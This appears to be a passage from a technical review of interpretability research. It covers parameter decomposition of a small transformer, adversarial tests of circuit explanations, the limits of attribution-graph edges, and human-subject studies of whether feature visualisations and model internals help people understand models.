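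Features may also capture concepts that no single neuron represents. Haiku has features for the idea of opposites. Arora and colleagues looked for a counterpart in Llama with 54 questions in nine languages, such as "What is the opposite of big?" They found neurons for particular languages, for words such as "hot", and for scales such as temperature, but no single neuron for "opposite" that worked across the questions. The two models are not directly comparable, but we would expect this result if Llama spreads the concept over many neurons. A graph of neurons could include all of them, but someone would have to recognise that they belong together.

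The numerical comparison is limited too, because it covers only one grammatical task and uses sparse autoencoders. Transcoders would be a closer match for the neurons inside an MLP, but the paper compares its results with those from transcoders only through case studies.

Learned features, however, have drawbacks that a count of nodes does not show. They leave reconstruction errors, and they can split one concept into several narrow features. A narrow feature can also take over cases that a broader one should cover, so the broader one is inactive on some inputs that fit its label. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built on such features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms. A neuron can also have a misleading label, but the neuron itself is part of the model.

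Arora and colleagues recommend getting as much as possible from neurons until researchers know more about what the right features would look like. That seems reasonable for a step such as "say a capital", where one neuron has a large effect that anyone with the model can check. For "opposite", researchers would first need a way to find the group of neurons involved.

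## A graph of weight components, and why it cannot be run as a program

Neurons are part of the model but can be hard to label, while learned features are easier to label but only approximate the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for nodes that are both easy to label and part of the model, and used pieces of the weights. They argue that the weights and nonlinear functions carry out the computation, while activations are its results.

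This approach is called *parameter decomposition*. The researchers, half of them at the company Goodfire, applied it to a small four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

The pieces are *rank-one* matrices. Such a matrix multiplies its input by a fixed vector $V$ to get a single number, then writes that number times another fixed vector $U$. A weight matrix $W$ is approximately a sum of these parts:

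$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Here is a small matrix split into two parts, P and Q:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{P} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

On the input (3, 1), P computes 3 + 1 = 4 and outputs (8, 0), while Q computes 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs (0, 2). Their sum, (8, 2), is the output of the whole matrix. On the input (1, 1), Q computes 1 − 1 = 0 and outputs (0, 0), so only P contributes to the result, although none of the matrix's four weights is zero.

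The same matrix can be split in many other ways, such as one part per column, so the method needs a way to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to matter on as few inputs as possible. Removing a part that does not matter on a given input should leave the output unchanged. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents an earlier version of the method with similar criteria. Any difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts becomes a remainder, which should be removable on every input.

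The researchers split 24 matrices into parts, taking four attention matrices and two MLP matrices from each of the four layers. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but the finished decomposition uses about 10,000, and on average 205 matter at any one token. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

Because the method works on any weight matrix, it also splits the attention layers, which the Haiku graphs held fixed. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together make tokens attend to the tokens just before them. They do this across several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only pieces of the mechanism. When the researchers ablated the query parts one by one, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

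### Which parts matter on a given input

A part is *causally important* on an input if removing it would change the model's output. Testing 10,000 parts separately at every token would take too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues train another network to predict each part's importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1. Going by its published dimensions, this second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

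Training then tests the predictions by multiplying each part by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 1, then $m$ is 1 and the part stays. If $g$ is 0, $m$ can take any value from 0 to 1, so the part may be present, absent or weakened. Training rewards low values of $g$, but penalises any change in the model's output probabilities.

### Why the other parts must be removable in any combination

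Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the earlier method to Jenga, a game in which players try to pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. Two blocks may each be safe to remove only while the other is in place, so testing blocks one at a time can mislead, as it can with redundant causes.

Removing everything at once can also mislead. In the exclusive-or network, deleting either hidden neuron alone on the input (1, 1) changes the output, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. A test that only removed both would count neither as important, though both are important under the stricter rule.

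Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training text has its own invented part, which produces the right output by itself and is labeled important only on that text. Keeping only the important part would reproduce every answer, but the parts would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes. The stricter rule excludes this case because parts invented for other texts would corrupt the output whenever they were left on.

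The same rule should stop the method from splitting one mechanism into many narrow parts. When the decomposition was repeated with room for half, twice and four times as many parts, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000, by that experiment's count. In transcoders, the number of features grew almost in proportion to the room available.

Testing every combination of values of $r$ is impossible, so the earlier method drew them at random, which rarely finds the worst ones. The new method adds an *adversary*, an optimiser that adjusts the values step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. A commenter on Drori's post about sparse models had proposed a similar test for pruned circuits.

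An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. Suppose 100 idle parts each add a little noise to a token's score, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. Their total effect is zero if all of them are kept or all are removed. But an adversary that removes only the 50 negative ones raises the score by 5, which can easily change the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to call such parts important, so in their main evaluation the adversary must use the same settings for all the texts in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in a single text.

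### From "princess" to "her"

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". To draw a graph for this prediction, the researchers searched for a smaller set of important parts that only had to keep "her" likely at that position. They used the adversary again, but let it change only parts that had mattered somewhere in the original prompt.

The resulting graph has 150 parts. The strength of an edge from part $s$ to part $t$ is

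$$\text{strength}_{s \to t} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} \cdot a_s \cdot g_s$$

where $a$ is the number that a part reads from its input. The researchers block gradients through all other parts, so an edge counts only the direct effect. The two strongest routes to "her" look like this:

```
"princess" ──> MLP, layer 1 ──> attention, layer 4 ──────┐
               female words     moves it to "lost"       │

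├──> "her"
"lost" ──────> MLP, layer 1 ──> MLP, layer 3 ────────────┘
               verbs            a pronoun is likely
```

On the upper route, two MLP parts in the first layer respond to "princess". One is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, some of them scientific. In the fourth layer, attention carries this information one token forward to "lost". The query and key parts involved are active on almost every token, so the model seems to copy from the previous word routinely. An attention output part then raises the score of "her". Ablating this one part in the full model made "his" the most likely word.

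The lower route starts at "lost". MLP parts in the first layer respond to verbs and activate parts in the third layer, one of which is often active when a pronoun comes next. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this route as promoting object pronouns. That label is probably too narrow, because "her" is possessive in this sentence, and the route also appears in their graph for "The prince lost his crown", where "his" is not an object pronoun.

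That second graph has 160 parts, 95 of which also appear among the first graph's 150. It lacks the parts for femaleness, as we would expect. The strongest parts on the route from "prince" are active in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones. The researchers suggest that "his" is the default and that the model needs evidence of a woman to choose "her". The ablation that turned "her" into "his" fits this explanation.

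### Six parts that seem to be enough

The researchers also pruned for the "princess" prompt by removing all the unchosen parts together, instead of setting them at random or adversarially. This left six parts, almost exactly the strongest ones on the two routes. The table shows the probability of "her" for each graph when the parts outside it are removed, set at random or set by the adversary.

| Graph | Others removed | Others random | Others set by adversary |
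|---|---|---|---|
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph does very well by the usual standard. It predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, and the same six parts also work for "The lady lost her crown". But the adversary's result shows that the graph leaves out parts that can completely change the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts promote "her" but do not suppress routes to other words. They did not try to interpret all of the 150-part graph, and even that graph falls short of the model's 58.6% in this test.

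The researchers' other case study gives some evidence that the extra 144 parts aren't mostly irrelevant, even if the adversary creates combinations the model never uses. In the prompt "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 54.7% after "v". Ablating the graph's attention output parts in the second layer lowers this to 1.5% in the full model, so these parts clearly matter. But if we keep only the graph's other parts, the probability stays near 100%, so the lenient test would have counted the attention output parts as dispensable. With the adversary, removing them lowers the probability to 2.1%.

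Bushnaq and colleagues believe that this problem affects a large fraction of published work on subnetworks, since most of it includes no adversarial test. The forum post announcing the paper, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says more cautiously that the result casts some doubt on such subnetworks. The result does not show which of them are wrong.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

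If a part's label is right, changing the part should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six parts in the third layer's MLP that are active on an emoticon's first character, but hardly active when the same character has another use. They replaced one part's vector $U$ with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

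Such an edit can be precise because changing $U$ affects the output only on inputs where the part is active. In the earlier example, if we change what P writes from (2, 0) to (0, 5), the output for (1, −1) stays the same, because P reads 0 on that input.

The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They measured how likely each edited model was to write "o", and how much its other predictions changed. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the edit "brain surgery" that requires no training, though it acknowledges that the edit falls short of fine-tuning. The decomposition that the edit relies on took 400,000 training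 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. They also measured success only on tokens where the chosen part is active, so an emoticon on which it is inactive would not count as a failure. The experiment provides good evidence about when this part is active. It provides little evidence about what the part originally contributed, since the edit overwrites that contribution, and it does not test any edge in a graph.

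### Combining explanations of single inputs

Like the execution traces of addition, each of these graphs covers one prompt. The stricter rule for removing parts is supposed to make it possible to combine them. Suppose the parts in $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. If every part outside $S_1$ can be present or absent on $x_1$, then adding $S_2$ should do no harm:

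$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

The same should hold for $x_2$. Researchers could then merge explanations of single prompts into an account of how the model handles pronouns or brackets, and eventually of the whole model. Merging the "princess" and "prince" graphs would give a set of 215 parts (150 + 160 − 95), which should still predict "her" on one prompt and "his" on the other.

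How far we can rely on this depends on how well the decomposition withstands the adversary. The table shows the KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. The adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in the batch.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
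| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model expects keep about 44% of their probability, on a geometric average. This is a substantial change, but the model can still write text that makes some sense. The search reached a divergence of 40.2 by changing only parts that were supposed to be unimportant. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the predictions at 40.2 are far worse than random guessing.

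The guarantee that explanations can be combined therefore does not hold for every combination. It may still hold for the ones researchers need, because merging two graphs is very different from searching for the worst possible setting. With random settings, the model's loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking whether the combinations someone would realistically use fail on the inputs that person cares about.

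The parts also leave out some of the model's ability. When the researchers kept only the parts with nonzero importance, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The method may also be unable to separate mechanisms that are always active together. A comment under the LessWrong version of the announcement, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says that the method would have trouble if many circuits in one layer were used on every token. The method favors having as few important parts as possible, which does little to separate such circuits.

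### A strength is not a function

Even if the parts were perfectly robust, the edges would show only how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, not what function connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish explaining an attribution graph like this one from explaining a *computational graph*, which we could use to calculate the output.

Suppose an edge has a strength of 2, and the source part has an importance of 1. The strength is then the gradient times the source's value $x$, and at least three functions fit:

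| Function | $x$ | Gradient | Strength | Output | Output if $x$ = 0 | Output if $x$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| $x + 1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

The strength alone does not determine the current output, which could be 1, 2 or 3. Nor does it determine the effect of removing the source, which lowers $x^2$ by 1 and the other two functions by 2. Writing the values of $x$ and the output next to the edge would help, but would still not determine the output at other values of $x$. For example, $x^2$ and $2x - 1$ have the same output and gradient at $x = 1$, but at $x = 5$ they give 25 and 9.

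We therefore have to run the original model again to find out what happens if "princess" becomes "duchess". The quotation-mark circuit in the sparse-trained model avoids this problem because its edges are the model's own weights. In the Haiku graphs, the edges into a feature add up to its input, but only for one prompt and with the attention patterns fixed.

### Why gradients miss saturated attention

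The gap between a gradient and the effect of removing something can be especially large in attention. A head uses the *softmax* function to turn its scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When one score is much higher than the rest, the softmax is *saturated*, meaning that score's weight is already close to 1 and can barely rise.

Take a head that chooses between two positions, one with a score of $s$ and the other with a score of 0. The weight on the first position is

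$$p = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 1}$$

and its gradient is $p(1 - p)$. If a single part supplies the whole of $s$, removing it makes the scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.5.

| Score $s$ | Weight $p$ | Drop estimated from the gradient | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

The estimate is reasonable for a score of 1, but about 1,100 times too small for a score of 10. The more firmly a part fixes the head's attention, the weaker its edge looks. Averaging the gradient over several points between $s$ and 0, as Marks and colleagues did in Pythia, would capture much more of the drop. Saturation distorts the edges in the graphs of weight parts, but it doesn't affect the choice of nodes, which depends on removing parts and checking the output.

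### What the graph is still useful for

Bushnaq and colleagues defend attribution graphs as a basic picture of how information flows between parts, and note that others have used transcoder graphs in the same way. Their ablations support this modest claim. In the bracket example, the two parts with the strongest edges to the output also mattered in the full model. Removing one lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 54.7% to 15.8%, removing the other lowered it to 24.3%, and removing both lowered it to 4.6%. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so these parts seem to determine which kind of bracket it closes.

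To make the graph runnable, researchers would have to replace each strength with a function. This should be fairly easy for the matrices that produce queries, keys and the inputs to MLP neurons, because apart from a rescaling step they only add up the outputs of earlier parts. It is harder after the neurons, where the effect of one part can depend on every other part that feeds the same neuron.

The researchers hope that most parts interact little, since unrelated mechanisms would otherwise disrupt each other. As a rough check, they measured how often pairs of parts strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs overlapped only slightly. Many of the larger overlaps were within groups of related parts or involved a few parts that overlap with almost all the others. The second layer had many more large overlaps, which the researchers take as a possible sign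 that the method decomposed that layer badly.

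## Experiments on people who are shown a model's internals

Most people who have read these graphs are the researchers who drew them. To find out whether a graph helps anyone else, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups do.

### What counts as being helped

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends four tasks for testing explanations on people:

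- **Prediction:** people read an explanation and predict what the model does on new inputs.
- **Identification:** people see the model's mistakes and look for the cause.
- **Intervention:** people propose a fix, and the researchers measure how often it works.
- **Agreement:** several people interpret the same material, and the researchers compare their answers.

For the prediction task, the measure is a difference between two probabilities:

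$$\text{Utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The subtraction matters because people can often guess what a model will do without the graph. If 80% of the people who see a graph predict the model's answer correctly, and 78% of those who don't see it do too, the graph has raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

Agreement needs a similar correction, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that we would expect by chance:

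$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The annotators who studied the failures of Qwen3 models judged whether a heatmap, a graph or neither explained each one. If they chose each answer equally often, they would agree on a third of the cases by chance. Their 71% agreement on instruction-following failures would then give a kappa of 0.57, and agreement on half of the mathematics cases would give 0.25.

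Another good test for a causal graph is to ask people to predict the effect of a change. A questionnaire can also easily measure how well informed people feel, but that feeling doesn't count as understanding in any of the four tasks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that experiments with people are usually expensive and that the results can depend on who takes part. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may confuse an expert in the field where the model is used, and vice versa.

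### Matching images to a neuron

The most thorough experiments concern image classifiers, whose neurons researchers often label using pictures that a computer generates to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from these pictures about neurons in the classifier Inception V1. This network applies the same neuron at every position in an image, so the experiments used the neuron's average activation over the whole image.

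In each trial, a participant chose which of two new photographs activates a neuron strongly. In two of the three conditions, the participant first saw nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These images were synthetic in one condition and photographs from the classifier's dataset in the other. The third condition had no reference images.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and, when correct, about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

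In a second experiment, with 23 people, photographs again helped more than synthetic images. Participants who saw only one strongly activating image were right in 73% of trials when it was a photograph and in about 65% when it was synthetic. With the full set of 18 images, the figures were 91% and 72%. People familiar with this type of network did no better than others, so the task doesn't seem to require expertise. Participants did only slightly better on neurons that looked especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

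Choosing the right photograph is easier than labelling the neuron, because a participant can match two images by colour or texture without being able to say what they have in common. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and did not know how the participants had done it.

The two photographs in each trial also came from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to dog faces and about half as strongly to car wheels. If the reference images show only dogs, a participant can answer every question about extreme images correctly without learning that the neuron also responds to wheels. The researchers chose extreme images deliberately, to measure the most that the pictures could help.

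### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of synthetic pictures argue that these show exactly what causes a neuron to respond, whereas photographs also contain things that merely tend to occur with the cause. A photograph of a dog's eyes, for example, usually shows the rest of its face. If so, synthetic pictures should be particularly useful for predicting how the neuron's response changes when part of an image is removed.

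Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this prediction on the same classifier. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron, then placed a square patch on one copy where it lowered the activation most and on the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more strongly.

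The experiment had five conditions, with 50 online participants in each. One group saw no reference images. The other four groups saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron. These were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the neuron's activation.

Without reference images, people were right in 60% of trials. They may have used general strategies, such as assuming that a patch over the main object does more harm than a patch over the sky. Accuracy rose to 67% with synthetic reference images and to between 66% and 67% with the other kinds. The two lead researchers also took the test, and the different kinds of reference images helped them about equally too.

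The pictures therefore added about 7 percentage points. To see how little this is, suppose that a participant either knows the answer or guesses between two options. If the participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials, the accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1 - k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to knowing the answer in 20% of trials, and 67% to knowing it in 34%. In the earlier matching task, 92% accuracy corresponds to knowing the answer in 84% of trials. People who can recognise what a neuron responds to may therefore be poor at predicting which part of an image causes the response.

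People did no better with the blurred photographs than with ordinary ones, even though each blurred photograph showed which part mattered most. They may have had trouble applying this information to a new image, where the important part can look different or be hard to find.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

A larger network might have enough neurons for each concept to have its own, which would make the neurons easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the matching task to compare nine image models. The smallest, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1), has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

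More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons and similar units. For each model, the researchers chose a layer at random and then a unit within it. They discarded answers from people who failed practice questions, missed obvious answers or responded implausibly fast.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Photographs again helped more than synthetic pictures, even for the newer model with the most useful synthetic pictures, which was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images.

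The 80% figure is also optimistic, because these trials used images that produced extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance fell dramatically for photographs that produced less extreme ones.

The study gives some evidence against the hope that networks will become easier to interpret simply by growing. But the models it compared are small by the standards of language models, and it tested single units rather than directions in activation space, so it does not show that the features of a large language model are as hard to read as its neurons.

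### Pictures that are easier to name

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, try to make synthetic pictures less confusing. They generate pictures that produce activations throughout the network similar to those produced by real images, instead of making one neuron's activation as large as possible. The resulting pictures contain fewer repeated patterns and look more like paintings of recognisable objects.

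The researchers tested them on 58 volunteers, who did three tasks:

1. They read the name of a class, such as a breed of dog, and rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture shows it.
2. They saw real images that strongly activate a hidden neuron and rated how well a synthetic picture matches them.
3. They saw a picture of an unnamed class and described it in their own words. A language model then measured how close the description was to the class name.

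The new pictures did best on all three tasks. In the third, the median similarity between description and name was more than 0.2 higher than with the older methods.

The first two tasks measure whether a picture looks right to someone who already knows the answer. The third is a better test of understanding, but it covers only the network's outputs, which have names in advance, unlike the hidden neurons in a causal graph.

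A picture can also be easier to name because it shows things that the network does not use. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the features by their relevance to the output, their picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of the spores. The unweighted picture shows more of the mushroom, including the stem, and the researchers acknowledge a tradeoff between ease of interpretation and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. Their standard method for classes does not use the weighting, so a volunteer who names the mushroom correctly may have relied on parts that the network does not use.

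In a second study, 42 people did the task with covered images. The table shows how often people chose correctly with pictures from the new method, VITAL, and from three older ones. DeepInversion cannot produce pictures for hidden neurons.

| Method | Output neurons | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

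These figures are much higher than the 67% in the earlier experiment, although the networks and questions were different. The study used only four output neurons and nine hidden ones, so the questions may have been unusually easy. It reports no results for photographs or for people without reference images, so we cannot calculate how much any of the pictures helped. The comparison favours the new method but does not overturn the finding that photographs work at least as well as synthetic pictures.

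### A simple model shown in full

A linear model has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so a person can check its whole computation. If seeing a model's internals always helps people notice its mistakes, it should help with a linear model.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its internal calculation or only its prediction. The models made the same predictions in all four conditions, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people saw.

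The researchers first asked people to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the workings of the two-input model did this best. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely when they made their own estimates. And when the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were less likely to notice and correct it than people who saw only the prediction.

Someone can predict a model's output well and still miss its mistakes. Suppose a model values an apartment at \$300,000 per bathroom plus \$1,000 per square foot. It would value a 700-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at \$1.6 million. Anyone who can see the two numbers can calculate this. To notice that the price is absurd, they also have to realise that the apartment is unusual and that two extra bathrooms would hardly add \$600,000 to its value. Doing the calculation doesn't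 help them realise this, and may distract them from it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely explanation is information overload. People who had to take in the model's workings as well as the apartment's details would have had less attention left to notice what was strange about it. Another possibility is that a visible calculation makes a result look justified. A simpler display would reduce overload, but if the second explanation is right, it might make the calculation look even more convincing.

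The display made people better at one of the four tasks, prediction, and worse at another, detecting mistakes. Researchers who measured only prediction would have concluded that showing people the model's workings only helped.

### Liking an explanation without predicting better

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed people information from inside a language model. They asked 80 adults in the United States to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and then talk to it for ten minutes. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

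The researchers found a direction in the model's activation space for each of eight traits, such as empathy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each direction was the difference between the average activations from responses that showed the trait and the average from responses that showed its opposite. When the model read a user's instructions, the researchers scored how far its activations at the last token pointed along each direction. Of the participants, 42 saw these scores on a circular chart, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

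People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 on average and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But it had no measurable effect on what they did. Both groups wrote an average of about 1.6 versions of their instructions, and their chatbots had similar scores. The groups were also equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

After the conversation, people who had seen the chart trusted the chatbot more (5.60 out of 7) than people who had not (5.13). The researchers conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The change in trust from before the conversation to after it did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in final trust was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons that was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and one such result among ten could easily be due to chance.

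Before seeing the chart, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the model's internal scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse (counting the two ends of each scale as separate traits). For example, participants expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that users need such a tool.

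However, the scores measure the chatbot's behavior only indirectly. The researchers checked them against the trait levels that another language model had been asked to write into sample instructions. The match was good for some traits but poor for hallucination, where the scores explained only 34% of the variance. When a participant and the chart disagreed, the participant may sometimes have been right. Participants also did not repeat their predictions after seeing the chart, so the experiment cannot show whether the chart made them more accurate.

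In the experiments with photographs and synthetic pictures, people were more confident in the condition where they were more accurate, so confidence is sometimes a useful guide. But a high rating for helpfulness cannot replace a test of what people can predict.

### How large a diagram people can follow

The experiments above showed people a few pictures, numbers or scores. A causal graph adds another difficulty because readers have to follow its lines. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian and colleagues (2020) measured how this gets harder as a diagram grows. They asked people to find the shortest path between two nodes in diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes. They recorded accuracy and response time, along with brain activity, pupil size and heart rate as signs of mental effort.

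People had significant difficulty with dense diagrams of more than 50 nodes, and even with sparse ones of more than 100. Mental effort rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because people had given up. Low measured effort can mean either that a diagram is easy or that it is too hard for people to keep trying, so researchers need to measure accuracy as well.

By this standard, the quotation-mark circuit in the weight-sparse model, with 12 nodes, is easy to follow. The graph of weight parts for "princess" has 150 nodes, more than people handled well. It is not unusual for a pruned attribution graph to have 300 nodes and 20,000 edges. Each node then has about 133 edges on average, and no layout can keep the lines apart.

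The comparison is not exact, because people don't read an attribution graph by looking for the shortest path. Its nodes are labeled and arranged in layers, and readers can click on a node to see only its strongest edges, which makes each step much easier. But there can still be too many routes to follow. If a token influences the output through four layers of ten features each, and every feature feeds all the features in the next layer, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 routes. A reader who always follows the strongest edge will find only one of them, and it may carry only a small part of the total influence.

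Grouping the features into a few supernodes makes a diagram easily small enough for people to follow. But the completeness scores for the Haiku graphs apply only to the ungrouped versions, which are too large for most people to read.

### What carries over to attribution graphs

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment in which people use attribution graphs or circuits to answer questions about a model. *ADAG* notes that all earlier circuit tracing relied on researchers' ad hoc interpretation of each feature. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) compares feature groups made by people with groups made by a language model, but it judges interpretability with automated measures rather than human readers.

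The closest evidence is the profession classifier that improved after researchers removed 55 features they had chosen by hand. This is a success on the intervention task, but the researchers had developed the method themselves, and the experiment did not compare them with people who had less information.

Some of the results on images probably apply to language models. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which resembles showing people photographs. The experiments support using real examples, but they also suggest that people who learn what a feature does when it is most active may still be unable to predict what it does on ordinary text, where its activation is more moderate.

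The size of these effects is harder to generalize to text. People can take in nine photographs at a glance, but nine passages take time to read and may have several things in common. The image experiments also tested one neuron at a time, so they provide no evidence about whether people can combine dozens of labels and edges to correctly explain an output.

Participants in the apartment experiment saw a complete and exact calculation with at most eight inputs, and still overlooked large mistakes. An attribution graph is larger and less exact, so there is no reason to assume that it will make mistakes easier to spot. However, the participants were estimating prices, not investigating the model. An engineer who already knows that an answer is wrong, and has time to find out why, may get more from a detailed display. The result is therefore a stronger warning for people who check a model's answers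 as they arrive than for people who study a known failure.

### What an experiment on graph readers would measure

A useful experiment would need four groups of readers. The first would see only the prompt and the model's answer. The second would also see a heatmap of the important input tokens, which was often enough to explain the Qwen3 failures. The third would see a list of the labelled features without edges, and the fourth would see the full graph. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the edges help people.

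The questions would have to be difficult to answer from general knowledge. For example, participants could be shown the graph for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and asked what happens when researchers suppress the "Texas" neurons. Many people would guess without seeing the graph that the model names another capital. A better question would be about the six "state" neurons, which did not have the effect the graph suggests. Participants who trust the graph would probably get this wrong, and those who haven't seen it might do better.

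Other questions should use new prompts. Many of the lookup features in a graph for 36 + 59 respond only to particular digits, but a reader may expect the same features to be active for 47 + 28. Asking the reader which features will be active for 47 + 28 would show whether they have understood the general method or only memorised one example.

The researchers should also include some wrong graphs, for instance by swapping the labels of two groups or drawing the graph of a network with random weights. They should record people's confidence as well as their accuracy. If people find the wrong graphs as convincing as the real ones, their confidence in the real ones means little. The prompts should be a random sample, not a selection of successes like the published Haiku examples.

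Such an experiment would take a lot of work. Suppose a graph raises accuracy from 60% to 67%, the same gain as in the experiment with covered images. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 740 independent answers in each group. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the required number would be higher. The image experiment collected 900 answers per condition from people who needed only seconds for each one. If reading an attribution graph takes ten minutes, 740 answers require about 123 hours of reading for each group.

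## Language models as labellers and readers of graphs

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. Researchers therefore increasingly use language models to write the labels and, in newer systems, to group the nodes.

### How a model writes a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues applied to learned features and Choi and colleagues to Llama's neurons. One model describes a unit from the passages that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict the activations. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions $p$ and the real activations $a$:

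$$r = \frac{\overline{ap} - \bar{a}\,\bar{p}}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p}$$

The bars stand for averages and $\sigma$ for standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means the description doesn't help predict them.

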